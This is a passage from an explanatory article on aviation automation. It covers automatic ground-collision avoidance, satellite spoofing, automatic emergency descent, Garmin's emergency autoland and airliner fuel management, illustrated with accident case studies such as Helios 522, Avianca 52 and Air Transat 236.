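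The recorded data showed no system failure that could have contributed to the crash. An altitude of 100 feet is a valid setting, which a crew might need near an airport at sea level, and the autopilot did not check it against the height of the mountains ahead. The terrain warning system had data on the mountains, but it could only alert the person in the cockpit, who intended to crash.

On the flight to Barcelona that morning, the co-pilot had also selected 100 feet several times while the captain was out of the cockpit. The aircraft was already descending, and these changes did not affect its path because of the autopilot modes in use. The aircraft transmitted its selected altitude to the ground, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it.

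The FAA defines controlled flight into terrain as inadvertent, so the category excludes deliberate crashes. The BEA's eleven recommendations concerned pilots' health, medical confidentiality and support. Other parties, however, proposed letting the aircraft or people on the ground take control.

### How Auto GCAS works

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. The Air Force developed it on an experimental F-16 in the mid-1980s. It worked, but aircraft computers could not yet store enough data for operational use, according to *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems*, from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. The Air Force began installing it on operational F-16s in 2014.

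The system continuously predicts what would happen if the aircraft started a recovery now. Bice, Howard and Skoog (1990), in *Aircraft ground collision avoidance and autorecovery systems device*, an Air Force patent, described an early version of the calculation. The computer works out how much height the aircraft would lose in a recovery and uses that to set the altitude at which it must begin:

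recovery altitude = terrain height + height lost in the recovery + safety margin

An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 500 knots descends about 420 feet every second, and a pull-up at 5 g takes roughly 730 feet. If the system needs one second to react and level the wings, and the margin is 150 feet, the recovery must start 1,300 feet above the terrain.

Auto GCAS waits until a pilot would no longer have time to react. Aviation Today (2018) reported that a test pilot who worked on the system put that time at 1.5 seconds, based on testing. The aircraft then rolls its wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the recovery at any time.

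The system activates late because its designers wanted it first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the mission, and only then to prevent a collision. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains that avoiding unnecessary activations ranks above the recovery itself because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose and would soon switch off a system that interrupted them.

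The Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at more than 8 g, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. The system levelled the wings and pulled up while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover.

In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the US Navy would begin fitting the system to Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic-warfare aircraft.

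### Airliners that avoid traffic automatically

Some airliners already avoid other aircraft automatically. The traffic collision avoidance system, or TCAS, exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are on course to collide, it typically instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. On most airliners, a pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus has offered an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre since 2009, beginning with the A380. The pilots can still disconnect the autopilot.

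Automatic flight makes a quick and correct response to a warning more likely. Over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. The other aircraft was also descending, in line with its own TCAS instruction, and the two collided, killing 71 people.

Avoiding traffic requires a much gentler manoeuvre than escaping terrain. A typical TCAS instruction is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, which moves the aircraft 500 feet in 20 seconds. A mistaken instruction is usually harmless. A terrain escape needs full thrust and may take the aircraft close to a stall, so a false activation could injure people who are not wearing seat belts.

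### Why don't airliners pull up by themselves?

Engineers have tested the idea on civil aircraft. Warwick reported in *Flight International* that Honeywell had modified its terrain warning system to steer a twin-engine King Air away from terrain through the autopilot. The company said a version for fly-by-wire airliners could prevent a deliberate crash by taking control from a pilot or hijacker.

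But Don Bateman, the Honeywell engineer who invented the terrain warning system, expected airlines to want proof from millions of flights, according to AeroSafety World (2008). In 2018, Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today that they had no plans for such a system in the near future.

Interest in automatic recovery systems has continued. FlightGlobal's *Atlas 767 probe sees potential to adapt military terrain-escape system* covered the investigation of an Atlas Air cargo flight that crashed in Texas in February 2019, killing all three people on board. The first officer had pushed the nose down after go-around mode was accidentally activated. Albright wrote in *Auto-Recovery Systems Are Part Of Bizav Pilots’ Future* that these systems were reaching the next generation of business jets.

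**Manoeuvrability.** An airliner can level off from a shallow descent without losing much height. At 240 knots and 5 degrees nose-down, a 2 g pull-up loses only about 20 feet once it has begun. The climb that follows is harder. In the ridge example, the aircraft rises about 16 feet for every 100 feet it moves forward, and many mountainsides are steeper. An airliner therefore has to start its escape much earlier than a fighter, at a point when the crew may still be planning to turn away.

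Supporters reply that the aircraft does not have to go straight ahead. If a left turn, a right turn and a climb are all possible, the system can wait to intervene until only one safe path remains. Trombetta (2016), in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests*, studied automatic escape for heavy aircraft using several possible paths. Gahan (2019), in *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*, extended this approach and reported more flight tests. These were research flights, so they support the method but do not show how often it would activate unnecessarily in airline service.

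The crew would also have some time to act after the warning before an automatic climb had to begin. In the ridge example, the climb could begin as late as about 8 seconds after the warning and still clear the crest by 300 feet.

The FAA's guidance allows hidden faults in a terrain warning system to cause a false alert up to once in 10,000 flight hours. If the 35 million jet flights in 2025 lasted two hours on average, that limit would permit 7,000 false alerts a year. Crews can cope with a false alert, but an unnecessary automatic pull-up could cause serious injuries, as the false pitch-downs on Qantas 72 did. If regulators classed such a pull-up as hazardous, the equipment would have to be 1,000 times more reliable in this respect, with a limit of one in 10 million hours, or seven a year.

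Supporters can point to the fighter system, which designers built to avoid unnecessary activations. They can also argue that pilots sometimes dismiss real warnings. In May 2012, the crew of a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia switched off the terrain warning system because they thought its database was wrong. The aircraft hit Mount Salak 38 seconds after the first warning, killing all 45 people on board. Investigators found in simulator tests that the crew could have avoided the crash if they had acted within 24 seconds.

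**Database errors.** Terrain databases go out of date mainly because airports build runways and developers put up towers. An aircraft may get a false alert when it approaches a runway that isn't in its database, and it gets no alert for a tower that isn't there. The FAA requires manufacturers to have a way of informing operators about updates, but its guidance lets operators decide whether an update is worth buying. IATA lists out-of-date terrain databases as a safety issue and now checks them in its airline audits. An automatic system would need stricter control of its data, but this problem is probably easier to solve than the aircraft's limited climb performance.

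### Satellite navigation spoofing

A spoofing transmitter broadcasts false satellite signals that an aircraft's receiver accepts as genuine. Jamming, which blocks the real signals, typically triggers a warning, but the Irish broadcaster RTÉ explains that spoofing can produce a wrong position that looks normal. The FAA says that look-ahead functions should switch off when the position is too inaccurate, but this protection may fail if the receiver does not detect the error.

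If the aircraft's position data is false, the terrain warning system may compare its path with the wrong part of the map. Hunt, reporting for CNN in 2026, described pilots hearing "Pull up!" while flying at a safe altitude. A false position over flat ground could also suppress a real warning near a mountain.

The problem has grown quickly. RTÉ cites more than 430,000 cases of jamming and spoofing in 2024. The Swedish Transport Agency counted 733 reports of interference by late August 2025, up from 55 in all of 2023. BB.LV's *Aircraft Leap of a Thousand Miles* (May 2026), a Latvian news report based on data supplied to the BBC, described a rapid increase in spoofing in Europe, especially around the Baltic. Some aircraft's systems showed positions that were off by hundreds or thousands of kilometres.

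EASA lists false terrain alerts among the common symptoms of spoofing. In late November 2026, the airspace regions around Ankara and the United Arab Emirates topped its weekly list of areas affected by jamming and spoofing. EASA (2026) revised its safety bulletin in July, adding standard phrases for pilots and controllers, as well as new training requirements.

False data can also stay in the navigation system and cause alerts hours later, near the destination. A manager at a European airline told the newspaper Dawn that crews should fly the escape manoeuvre the first time, even if they suspect a false alarm. If the alert returns and they have found no danger, they may have to switch it off. *“PULL UP, PULL UP!” yet again*, by the RNT Foundation, a US group that campaigns for more resilient navigation, warns that pilots may get used to false alerts and ignore real ones.

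Spoofing is currently the strongest objection to automatic recovery, because it can affect many aircraft at once and cause the same error in every system that uses satellite position. An airliner in cruise has little spare performance for a sudden climb, and there may be another aircraft 1,000 feet above it. IFALPA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation*, a 2026 bulletin from the pilots' federation, says that spoofing may also feed errors into TCAS, the traffic collision avoidance system.

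Designers could require the radio altimeter to confirm that the ground is near before the aircraft pulls up. Most airliner radio altimeters read only up to about 2,500 feet, so this would prevent false recoveries in cruise. But it would bring back the blind spot of the first warning systems, because an aircraft high above a valley might get no reading until it was almost at the mountainside. A better check is to compare the rise and fall of the ground below with the stored map. Military aircraft have used this technique for decades, though there is little to compare over the sea or a flat plain.

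Automatic recovery would also help least on the aircraft where it is easiest to install, fly-by-wire airliners. They already have computers that could carry it out, but Airbus counts no fatal terrain accidents among them in the past decade. Many of the remaining accidents involve older aircraft and turboprops, which would need extensive modification. On newer airliners, automatic recovery would mainly help in the rare cases where the pilots are unconscious, badly confused or, as on Germanwings 9525, unwilling to pull up. A system that pilots can override, like the F-16's, could help in the first two cases, but a pilot determined to crash could switch it off.

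## What happens if no pilot can fly?

On most airliners, the autopilot keeps following its last settings until somebody changes them or the fuel runs out. Some newer airliners can descend by themselves if the cabin loses pressure, but they cannot then choose an airport and land. More than 2,500 smaller aircraft have a system that can do this.

### Helios 522

On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Larnaca, Cyprus, for Athens and Prague with 121 people on board. Investigators concluded that an engineer who had tested the cabin for leaks that morning left the pressurisation control on manual. The pilots missed the setting in their checks, so air escaped through a partly open valve as the aircraft climbed.

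As Helios Airways Flight 522 climbed through about 12,000 feet, a warning horn sounded. The aircraft used the same horn for low cabin pressure in flight and wrong takeoff settings on the ground, and the pilots reacted as if it were the takeoff warning. They disconnected the autopilot, soon re-engaged it and kept climbing. The captain was talking to an engineer by radio about a cooling fault when he stopped responding at about 28,900 feet. According to the official Greek investigation, AAIASB's *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006), hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, had incapacitated both pilots.

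The autopilot flew the programmed route to Athens. The FAA's *Helios Airways Flight 52, HCY522* describes how the aircraft followed the approach to the runway, passed over the airport, flew the published go-around route and joined a holding pattern. The aircraft stayed at 34,000 feet throughout because nobody had selected a lower altitude.

Greek fighter pilots flew alongside and saw the first officer slumped over the controls and the captain's seat empty. At 11:49 local time, a flight attendant with a commercial pilot's licence sat down in the captain's seat. The left engine ran out of fuel a minute later and the right engine ten minutes after that. The aircraft hit a hillside at 12:03, and everyone on board died.

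The autopilot had worked normally for two and a half hours, but it had no function for descending when the cabin lost pressure, finding a runway or telling controllers that the crew had stopped responding. Similar accidents still happen on smaller aircraft. A Cessna Citation business jet crashed in Virginia in June 2023, killing four people. US investigators thought an unexplained loss of cabin pressure had probably incapacitated the pilot, according to AVweb's *Hypoxia Likely Cause Of Deadly Cessna Citation Crash*.

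### Automatic emergency descent

If a cabin loses pressure at cruising altitude, the people inside may be able to act usefully for only 15 seconds or less, according to Airbus' *Safety Innovation #9* (2023). The pilots have to put on oxygen masks and descend at once. The A350-1000, which entered service in 2018, was the first large airliner that could make this descent without the pilots.

When cabin pressure falls below a set limit, the system alerts the crew. Airbus (2018) explained that if they do not react within 15 seconds, the system engages the autopilot, which quickly takes the aircraft down to a safe altitude. The descent takes high ground into account, unlike the one the Germanwings co-pilot selected. Conscious pilots can start the descent by pressing a button and extending the speedbrakes, which leaves them more time to talk to controllers and the cabin. *Automatic Emergency Descent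 System*, a SKYbrary article on such systems in general, describes a warning and countdown on the main flight display, which the crew can cancel.

An aircraft that descends at 6,000 feet per minute needs five minutes to get from 40,000 feet to 10,000, where people can breathe without a mask. The passengers' oxygen on the Helios aircraft lasted about 12 minutes, so a descent at that rate would have reached 10,000 feet before the oxygen ran out if it had begun when the masks dropped.

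It might not have begun when the horn sounded, because the Helios pilots were still conscious and could have cancelled the countdown if they misunderstood the warning. But a message that names the problem is harder to misread than a horn with two meanings. A system that acts when nobody responds could also have helped once the pilots had passed out.

After the descent, the aircraft levels off to give the pilots time to recover. If they don't, it flies on until the fuel runs out, which happens sooner because jet engines burn more fuel at low altitude. The function responds only to a loss of cabin pressure, so it would do nothing if fumes or food poisoning had disabled both pilots.

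### Garmin's emergency autoland

The US avionics company Garmin set out to automate the rest of the flight. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, Garmin was inspired by the loss of a Learjet whose crew stopped responding over the United States in October 1999. The jet flew on for nearly four hours before it crashed in South Dakota, killing the golfer Payne Stewart and five others. Garmin began flight tests of an emergency autoland system in 2014, and the FAA first certified it in 2020.

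The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three ways in which the system can start:

- A pilot or passenger presses a button, which is on the instrument panel or the cabin ceiling.
- The aircraft flies erratically. The system steadies it, checks whether the pilot responds and takes over if not.
- A separate emergency descent mode has already brought the aircraft down, and the pilot still does not respond.

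The descent mode starts immediately if the cabin loses pressure. It can also start if the pilot has not touched the controls or the panel for a long time, but it first displays "Are you alert?" Twin & Turbine (2023) reported that on a King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, the mode takes the aircraft down to 15,000 feet, and the landing system takes over if it detects no pilot input for one minute.

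The flight then continues as follows:

1. The autopilot levels the wings and holds the speed, or climbs if there is high ground nearby, while the computer looks for an airport.
2. The transponder, which identifies the aircraft on radar, sends the emergency code 7700. A synthetic voice broadcasts a Mayday on the frequency the pilot last used and on 121.5 megahertz, the emergency frequency.
3. After 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other aircraft, the voice announces "pilot incapacitation", the chosen airport and runway, and the minutes until landing.
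4. The cockpit screens replace most of the instruments with a map, the time remaining and videos for the passengers. Anyone in a front seat with a headset can press a screen to talk to controllers.
5. The aircraft flies around known terrain and storms to the start of a satellite-guided approach. If it arrives too high or too fast, it circles in a holding pattern. It lowers the landing gear and flaps by itself.
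6. Near the runway it straightens its nose, flares and reduces the power to idle, much as an airliner's autoland does.
7. The system brakes to a stop on the runway, shuts down the engines and broadcasts that a disabled aircraft is blocking it.

A pilot can cancel the automatic landing by pressing the ordinary autopilot disconnect button on the control wheel or the autopilot button on the panel. AOPA's *Hands off* reported after a demonstration flight that a passenger could do the same by accident, so the screen then explains how to restart the system. Passengers have to keep their hands and feet off the controls, which move by themselves.

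The system cannot detect other aircraft, has no connection to TCAS and does not follow controllers' instructions. If the satellite signal is lost, the aircraft flies straight ahead and does not attempt to land until the signal returns, so jamming could keep it in the air. It also cannot go around if something is wrong at the last moment. *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021), an article for EASA, adds that the system may not work if the aircraft has a mechanical fault or runs out of fuel.

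Regulators accepted a less reliable system than an airliner's autoland because it would be used only when no pilot could fly. Phil Straub, head of Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the loss of the crew is a "post-catastrophic" event. Suppose a system fails in one landing out of 100. An airline that used it for ordinary landings would have about one accident every 100 flights, but if the only pilot has collapsed and nobody else can fly, the system turns an almost certain crash into a 99% chance of landing safely.

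Garmin could therefore leave out much of the duplicated equipment that airliners carry for Category III landings, and the aircraft does not need a ground-based instrument landing system. Straub would not say which requirements the regulators had relaxed.

### How it chooses an airport

The computer considers airports within 200 nautical miles that have a satellite-based approach with vertical guidance. For the King Air B200, the runway must have a hard surface and be at least 4,000 feet long, and a width of 100 feet is preferred. The computer favors airports with a control tower and avoids the main airports in the busiest US airspace. It gives each factor a weighted score and picks the runway with the best total.

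Garmin has not published the weights, so the ones in this example are invented. Each airport that meets the basic requirements starts with 100 points. It loses one point for every 2 nautical miles of distance, one for every knot of crosswind, 15 for a runway narrower than 100 feet and 10 for having no tower. The aircraft is a King Air at 15,000 feet with fuel for another 300 nautical miles.

| Airport | Distance (nautical miles) | Runway (feet) | Tower | Crosswind (knots) | Score |
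|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3,500 × 75 | No | 5 | Ruled out: runway too short |
| B | 20 | 5,000 × 75 | No | 14 | 51 |
| C | 36 | 7,000 × 100 | Yes | 8 | 74 |
| D | 30 | 9,000 × 150 | Yes | 6 | Ruled out: thunderstorm on the approach |
| E | 110 | 10,000 × 150 | Yes | 4 | 41 |

The aircraft heads for C, although A, B and D are closer. A three-degree descent loses about 320 feet per nautical mile, so the aircraft needs about 47 nautical miles to come down from 15,000 feet to an airport near sea level. C is only 36 nautical miles away, so the aircraft has to fly the other 11 in a holding pattern.

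If the thunderstorm then moves over C, the system rules out C as well and turns the aircraft towards B. The choice of B depends on the weights. If having no tower lowered an airport's score by 25 points instead of 10, B's score would fall to 36, and the aircraft would fly on to E.

Suppose C's runway is closed for repairs. Its score is still 74, because the system does not read notices of runway closures. People on the ground would have to hear the warning in the radio broadcasts and clear the runway before the aircraft arrived, but at an airport without a tower, there might be nobody listening.

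### The King Air in Colorado

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers left Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 p.m. Garmin's emergency autoland system landed it at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, about 36 minutes later. Garmin called this the first use of the system "from start-to-finish in an actual emergency", according to King Air magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

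AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* quotes at length the account given by the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. According to the operator, the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. Both pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency descent and landing systems "automatically engaged exactly as designed". Early reports mistakenly said that a pilot had collapsed, because the aircraft's radio was announcing "pilot incapacitation". Firefighters met both men after they had walked off the aircraft, and neither needed treatment.

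Nobody pressed the Autoland button. *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, an article by Ryan on the aviation site AVweb, says that the systems engaged by themselves and the crew let them continue, although its title suggests that the crew activated them.

The pilots' inaction probably helped trigger the landing system. A loss of pressure directly triggers only the descent. The landing system should then check for a response from the pilots and take over only if it detects none, so a single input during that check would normally have prevented the takeover. The operator's statement does not mention this check, and the pilots have not spoken publicly.

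The announcement was wrong because its wording is fixed. The system treats a lack of input as incapacity and has no message for a crew who are awake and watching. The operator said the reports of incapacitation came "solely" from these automated broadcasts.

The operator gave several reasons for leaving the system on. The aircraft was in cloud, in icing conditions and over mountains, and the pilots did not know why the pressure had failed. They also could not take back the radios or the choice of airport without turning off the automatic flying. The operator said the pilots monitored the flight and were ready to take over.

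The crew had trouble telling anyone this. Another pilot heard a man report the pressure loss on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask. According to AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado*, the only voice from the aircraft on the tower frequency was the synthetic one. A controller cleared the King Air to land on any runway, "if you can hear me".

According to one broadcast, the aircraft was two miles from the airport but 19 minutes from landing. It had crossed high ground at 18,000 feet and was still too high to land, so it circled down near the airport. At 18,000 feet, people without oxygen think slowly and may eventually pass out. The system was right to stay above the mountains, but if the pilots had not had masks, they would have spent longer in thin air than they would during its usual descent to 15,000 feet.

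Pilots disagree about the crew's decision. In *He Says, She Says*, King Air instructor Joe Casey argued that the flight did not need saving, and that the pilots who cope best with a loss of pressure take the controls first and use the automation afterwards. His wife, Deanna Casey, also a King Air instructor, defended the crew's right to choose under stress, though she said she would probably have taken over herself and expected future training to recommend doing so.

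The King Air's flight manual limits the system to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The operator cited the pilot in command's authority to deviate from the rules in an emergency. That is a reasonable legal defence, but Joe Casey's argument is better advice for the next crew. By leaving the system on, the pilots gave up the ability to go around and most of their radio contact, and the airport had to close. They could not have learned from the manual that the system cannot go around.

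Shortly after the landing, the FAA said it was investigating. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reported that the NTSB was still deciding whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. Neither agency appears to have published findings by early December 2026.

### How widely aircraft use it

In October 2026, Garmin said that more than 2,500 aircraft had its Autoland system, up from about 1,700 at the time of the Colorado landing. They include about 15 models, from piston aircraft to twin-engine jets. The single-engine Cirrus Vision Jet was among the first aircraft with the system in 2020. The first twin-engine jets followed in 2026, according to *Garmin Autoland Reaches 2,500 Aircraft Across 15 Models* (Comoglio, 2026).

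The FAA and EASA approved Autoland for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop, in September (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). Certification of three new versions of Cessna's Citation light jets was still in progress in October.

*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reported that month that the Colorado flight was still the only recorded activation in service. One success is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that worked only half the time would have an even chance of succeeding once. Most of the evidence comes from Garmin's own flights, which included about 800 automatic landings before certification. Even if none of them failed, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 270 landings fail, though a failure rate that low is easily good enough for an aircraft whose pilot is unconscious.

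### Airbus DragonFly

Airbus has tested a similar idea on an airliner. In January 2023 its research subsidiary, Airbus UpNext, described trials of a set of functions called DragonFly on an A350-1000 test aircraft. In a simulated crew incapacitation during cruise, the aircraft calculated a new route to a diversion airport, taking account of terrain, weather and restricted airspace. It also communicated with air traffic control and the airline's operations centre.

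The project also worked on automatic landings using cameras, other sensors and computer vision, so that the aircraft would not depend on an airport's radio beams. A third function helped pilots taxi and warned them about obstacles.

DragonFly showed that an airliner can plan and fly an automatic diversion. Test pilots were on board throughout, and Airbus presented the work as a feasibility study. A few successful trials cannot show how often the system would choose a bad airport or activate unnecessarily.

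### Why airliners still lack it

Airliners have less need of emergency autoland because they carry two pilots. If each pilot had a one in a million chance per hour of becoming incapacitated, and the two events were independent, the chance of both happening in the same hour would be one in a trillion. The main danger is a single cause that affects both pilots, as on Helios 522, and automatic emergency descent already deals with part of that risk. Flying with one pilot would remove the protection a second pilot provides and make automatic landing far more valuable.

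Emergency automatic landing has the same problem as automatic terrain recovery. A system that pilots could cancel would not stop someone determined to crash, but preventing them from cancelling it would leave a healthy crew unable to fly the aircraft after a false activation.

Finding a suitable runway is another obstacle. A King Air can land on a 4,000-foot runway, but a fully loaded long-haul jet needs a much longer and stronger one, and over an ocean the nearest may be hours away. Conventional autoland also works only where the airport has the right landing system and keeps its radio beams free of interference. Satellite guidance or cameras could allow automatic landings on more runways, but manufacturers would have to show that these systems are accurate enough for a large aircraft.

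Large airports are also busy, so an airliner that ignored controllers' instructions could force dozens of other flights to wait or divert, and might have to cross the paths of aircraft that had no time to move. Some Airbus aircraft can already follow TCAS instructions automatically, which would reduce the risk of a collision. Controllers would still have to clear other traffic from the approach and the runway.

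An A350 already has autopilots and landing equipment reliable enough to land in fog. A manufacturer would have to add software that detects that the pilots are incapacitated and chooses an airport. It would also have to add a way to lower the flaps and landing gear without the levers pilots normally use. Each addition creates new possible failures on an aircraft that may carry more than 300 people.

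Garmin's argument that a flight with no able pilot is already lost would support a lower standard for the emergency landing itself, but it does not apply when the system starts by mistake while both pilots are well. If regulators classed a false activation as a major failure, the limit of about one per 100,000 flight hours would still allow roughly 700 false activations a year across the world's jets. Each time, the crew would have to notice the activation and cancel it before the aircraft left its cleared route.

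## Who decides what to do when fuel runs low?

The pilots decide whether to divert. An airliner's systems measure the fuel, move it between tanks, predict how much will be left at landing and warn the crew when it is low. As of December 2026, no airliner appears to have a certified function that automatically diverts the aircraft when fuel is low. Emergency autoland on smaller aircraft takes fuel into account when it picks an airport, but low fuel does not activate it.

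The rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, make the pilot in command responsible for ensuring throughout the flight that the aircraft can reach an airport where it can land safely with its final reserve fuel still in the tanks. In the US, an airline dispatcher, who helps plan the flight and follows it from the ground, shares some of the responsibility. A captain may not continue towards an airport if either of them thinks the flight cannot finish safely, unless the captain believes there is no safer option.

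### A fuel plan

The plan below is for a two-hour flight in a jet about the size of a Boeing 737-800. The aircraft burns about 40 kg of fuel a minute in cruise and 37 kg in a holding pattern.

| Part of the plan | What it is for | Fuel (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Reaching the runway | 200 |
| Trip | Takeoff to landing at the destination | 5,000 |
| Contingency | Stronger headwinds or a longer route: 5% of trip fuel, or five minutes of holding if that is more | 250 |
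| Alternate | A missed approach at the destination, then about 25 minutes to another airport | 1,200 |
| Final reserve | 30 minutes of holding at 1,500 feet | 1,100 |
| Extra | The captain's choice, here because of forecast wind | 600 |
| **Total** | | **8,350** |

The final reserve is for emergencies, and no crew should plan to land with less. US rules for domestic airline flights require a larger reserve, enough for 45 minutes at cruising consumption. Airlines don't fill the tanks for every flight because a heavier aircraft burns more fuel, typically an extra 3% to 4% of the added weight every hour.

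### Two missed approaches

Suppose a headwind uses 150 kg of the contingency fuel, and the aircraft reaches its destination with 3,000 kg. Windshear, a sudden change in the wind, forces the crew to go around. They can work out how long they can afford to stay:

spare time = (fuel on board − alternate fuel − final reserve) / fuel burned per minute

The result is (3,000 − 1,200 − 1,100) / 37, or about 19 minutes. A second attempt uses about 600 kg of fuel, because the engines burn roughly 120 kg a minute for the first two minutes of the go-around, and flying back to the runway takes another ten minutes. The crew can therefore try once more, but they need to agree beforehand to leave if it fails.

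| Point in the flight | Fuel on board (kg) | Expected at landing at the alternate (kg) | What the crew do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First missed approach | 3,000 | 1,800 | Try again |
| Second missed approach | 2,400 | 1,200 | Commit to the alternate and leave at once |
| On course for the alternate | 2,100 | 1,200 | Declare "minimum fuel" |
| Controllers expect a 10-minute delay there | 1,700 | 830 | Declare "Mayday fuel" |

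A crew declares "minimum fuel" when it has committed to one airport and any change to its clearance might make it land with less than the final reserve. Here the margin is 100 kg of fuel, or less than three minutes of flying. Controllers must then tell the crew what delay to expect, or that there is none, but they do not have to give the aircraft priority.

A crew declares a fuel emergency by calling "Mayday, mayday, mayday, fuel". They must do this when they calculate that they will land with less than the final reserve, even at the nearest airport where a safe landing is possible. Controllers must then give the aircraft priority over other traffic. Because the call is based on the fuel predicted to remain at landing, the crew in this example make it with 1,700 kg still in the tanks. If controllers then remove the delay, the aircraft lands with 1,200 kg after all.

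The crew could instead have committed to the destination and waited there for about half an hour, using the fuel reserved for flying to the alternate airport. That can be sensible if the weather is improving and the destination has two runways, but it leaves them nowhere else to land if the airport closes.

### Avianca 52

On 25 January 1990, an Avianca Boeing 707 from Colombia ran out of fuel near New York's Kennedy airport. Bad weather had delayed arrivals, and controllers had put the aircraft in three holding patterns for a total of 77 minutes. During the third, the first officer said that they needed "priority", could hold for only about five more minutes and could no longer reach Boston, their alternate airport. The controllers let the flight continue towards Kennedy, but the next controller learned only that it could hold for about five more minutes.

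The crew abandoned their first approach because of windshear. The captain told the first officer to declare an emergency. The first officer told the controllers that the aircraft was running out of fuel, but never said "emergency" or "Mayday". A controller proposed sending the aircraft about 15 miles away before turning it back, and asked if it had enough fuel for that. The first officer agreed to the plan. The engines stopped a few minutes later, and the crash killed 73 of the 158 people on board.

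The NTSB blamed the crew for managing the fuel badly and failing to declare an emergency. It also criticised the handling of traffic and the lack of standard terms for low fuel. ICAO made the two calls described above international standards in 2012.

A clear emergency call does not guarantee priority either. In December 2023, a TUI Boeing 787 with 301 people on board tried to divert from Manchester in high winds. According to the AAIB, East Midlands Airport refused it for lack of capacity. The crew went to Birmingham instead, where they met windshear and declared a fuel emergency. The Independent reported that Birmingham cleared another aircraft to land first, which added 25 nautical miles to the 787's flight. At 220 knots, that distance takes about seven minutes and would use nearly half of the 15 minutes' extra fuel the crew had loaded. According to Travel Weekly, the controller had a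 high workload and missed the chance to prioritise the 787, which landed with less than two-thirds of its planned minimum fuel.

### How the aircraft predicts its landing fuel

The flight management computer divides the remaining route into segments and estimates the fuel for each:

predicted landing fuel = fuel on board now − sum of (segment distance / ground speed × fuel flow)

The computer estimates fuel flow from a stored model of the aircraft, using its weight, altitude and speed. Ground speed depends on the wind, which the computer partly takes from a forecast. If an aircraft has 240 nautical miles to go at an airspeed of 400 knots, it needs 36 minutes in still air but 45 minutes against an 80-knot headwind. In the extra nine minutes it burns about 360 kg of fuel, a third of the final reserve in the example.

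The computer's fuel prediction assumes that the aircraft will follow the programmed route, so it leaves out a holding pattern or detour until someone enters it. Extra drag can cause a larger error. In July 2000, the landing gear of a Hapag-Lloyd Airbus A310 would not retract after takeoff from Crete, and the crew continued towards Germany. The computer's fuel predictions did not allow for the drag of the extended gear. The aircraft ran out of fuel just short of the runway at Vienna, although everyone survived.

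A 737-800 has two low-fuel alerts. The flight management computer displays a message if it predicts less fuel at the destination than the reserve the crew entered, so a wrong entry makes the message come too early or too late. A second alert appears when the fuel in either main wing tank falls to about 900 kg. In the example, both tanks would reach that level about 11 minutes after the second missed approach, and by then the crew had already chosen an airport.

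### Air Transat 236

Aircraft also move fuel automatically to keep their weight balanced. The Airbus A330 has a tank in its tail, and moving fuel into it reduces drag in cruise. Later in the flight, the system sends that fuel forward to the wings.

On 24 August 2001, an Air Transat A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Toronto to Lisbon with 306 people on board when a fuel line in the right engine began to leak. Mechanics had fitted mismatched parts, and the line had rubbed against a hydraulic pipe. During the leak, an automatic system moved about three tonnes of fuel forward from the tail. Some of it replaced fuel lost from the right wing, which slowed the growing imbalance between the wings and delayed the alert to the crew. An autopilot can similarly hide ice on a wing by compensating for its effects.

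The alert came almost an hour after the leak began and indicated only a fuel imbalance. Working from memory, the crew opened a valve that let the left wing's tanks feed the right engine. This is the usual remedy for an imbalance, but it sent more fuel towards the leak. They suspected a computer error at first, then diverted to the Azores. Both engines stopped, and the pilots glided for about 19 minutes before landing with everyone alive.

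Pilots can detect a leak like this by subtracting the fuel the engines have used from the fuel on board at takeoff and comparing the result with what is in the tanks. If an aircraft takes off with 8,150 kg and its engines have used 4,000 kg, the tanks should hold 4,150 kg. If they hold only 3,550 kg, 600 kg is missing. This comparison doesn't reveal a leak between the fuel meter and the engine, because the meter records the leaked fuel as used. The crew would have to notice an unusually high fuel flow instead. If the Air Transat crew had followed the fuel-leak checklist, they would have kept the valve closed, which would probably have saved enough fuel to keep the left engine running.

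Crews still do not always follow this checklist. In April 2025, the pilots of a Boeing 737 MAX that was leaking fuel diverted to London Stansted but did not complete the checklist and left the affected engine running. The AAIB (2026) found that they then used reverse thrust on landing, which increased the risk of fire.

### The Ryanair landing at Manchester

On 3 October 2025, a Ryanair 737-800 from Pisa landed at Manchester with 363 kg of fuel, about a third of its final reserve. Early reports gave lower figures, such as the "roughly 220 kg" in FlyMag's *One Shot To Land*, which is close to the 240 kg the aircraft recorded at the gate after taxiing.

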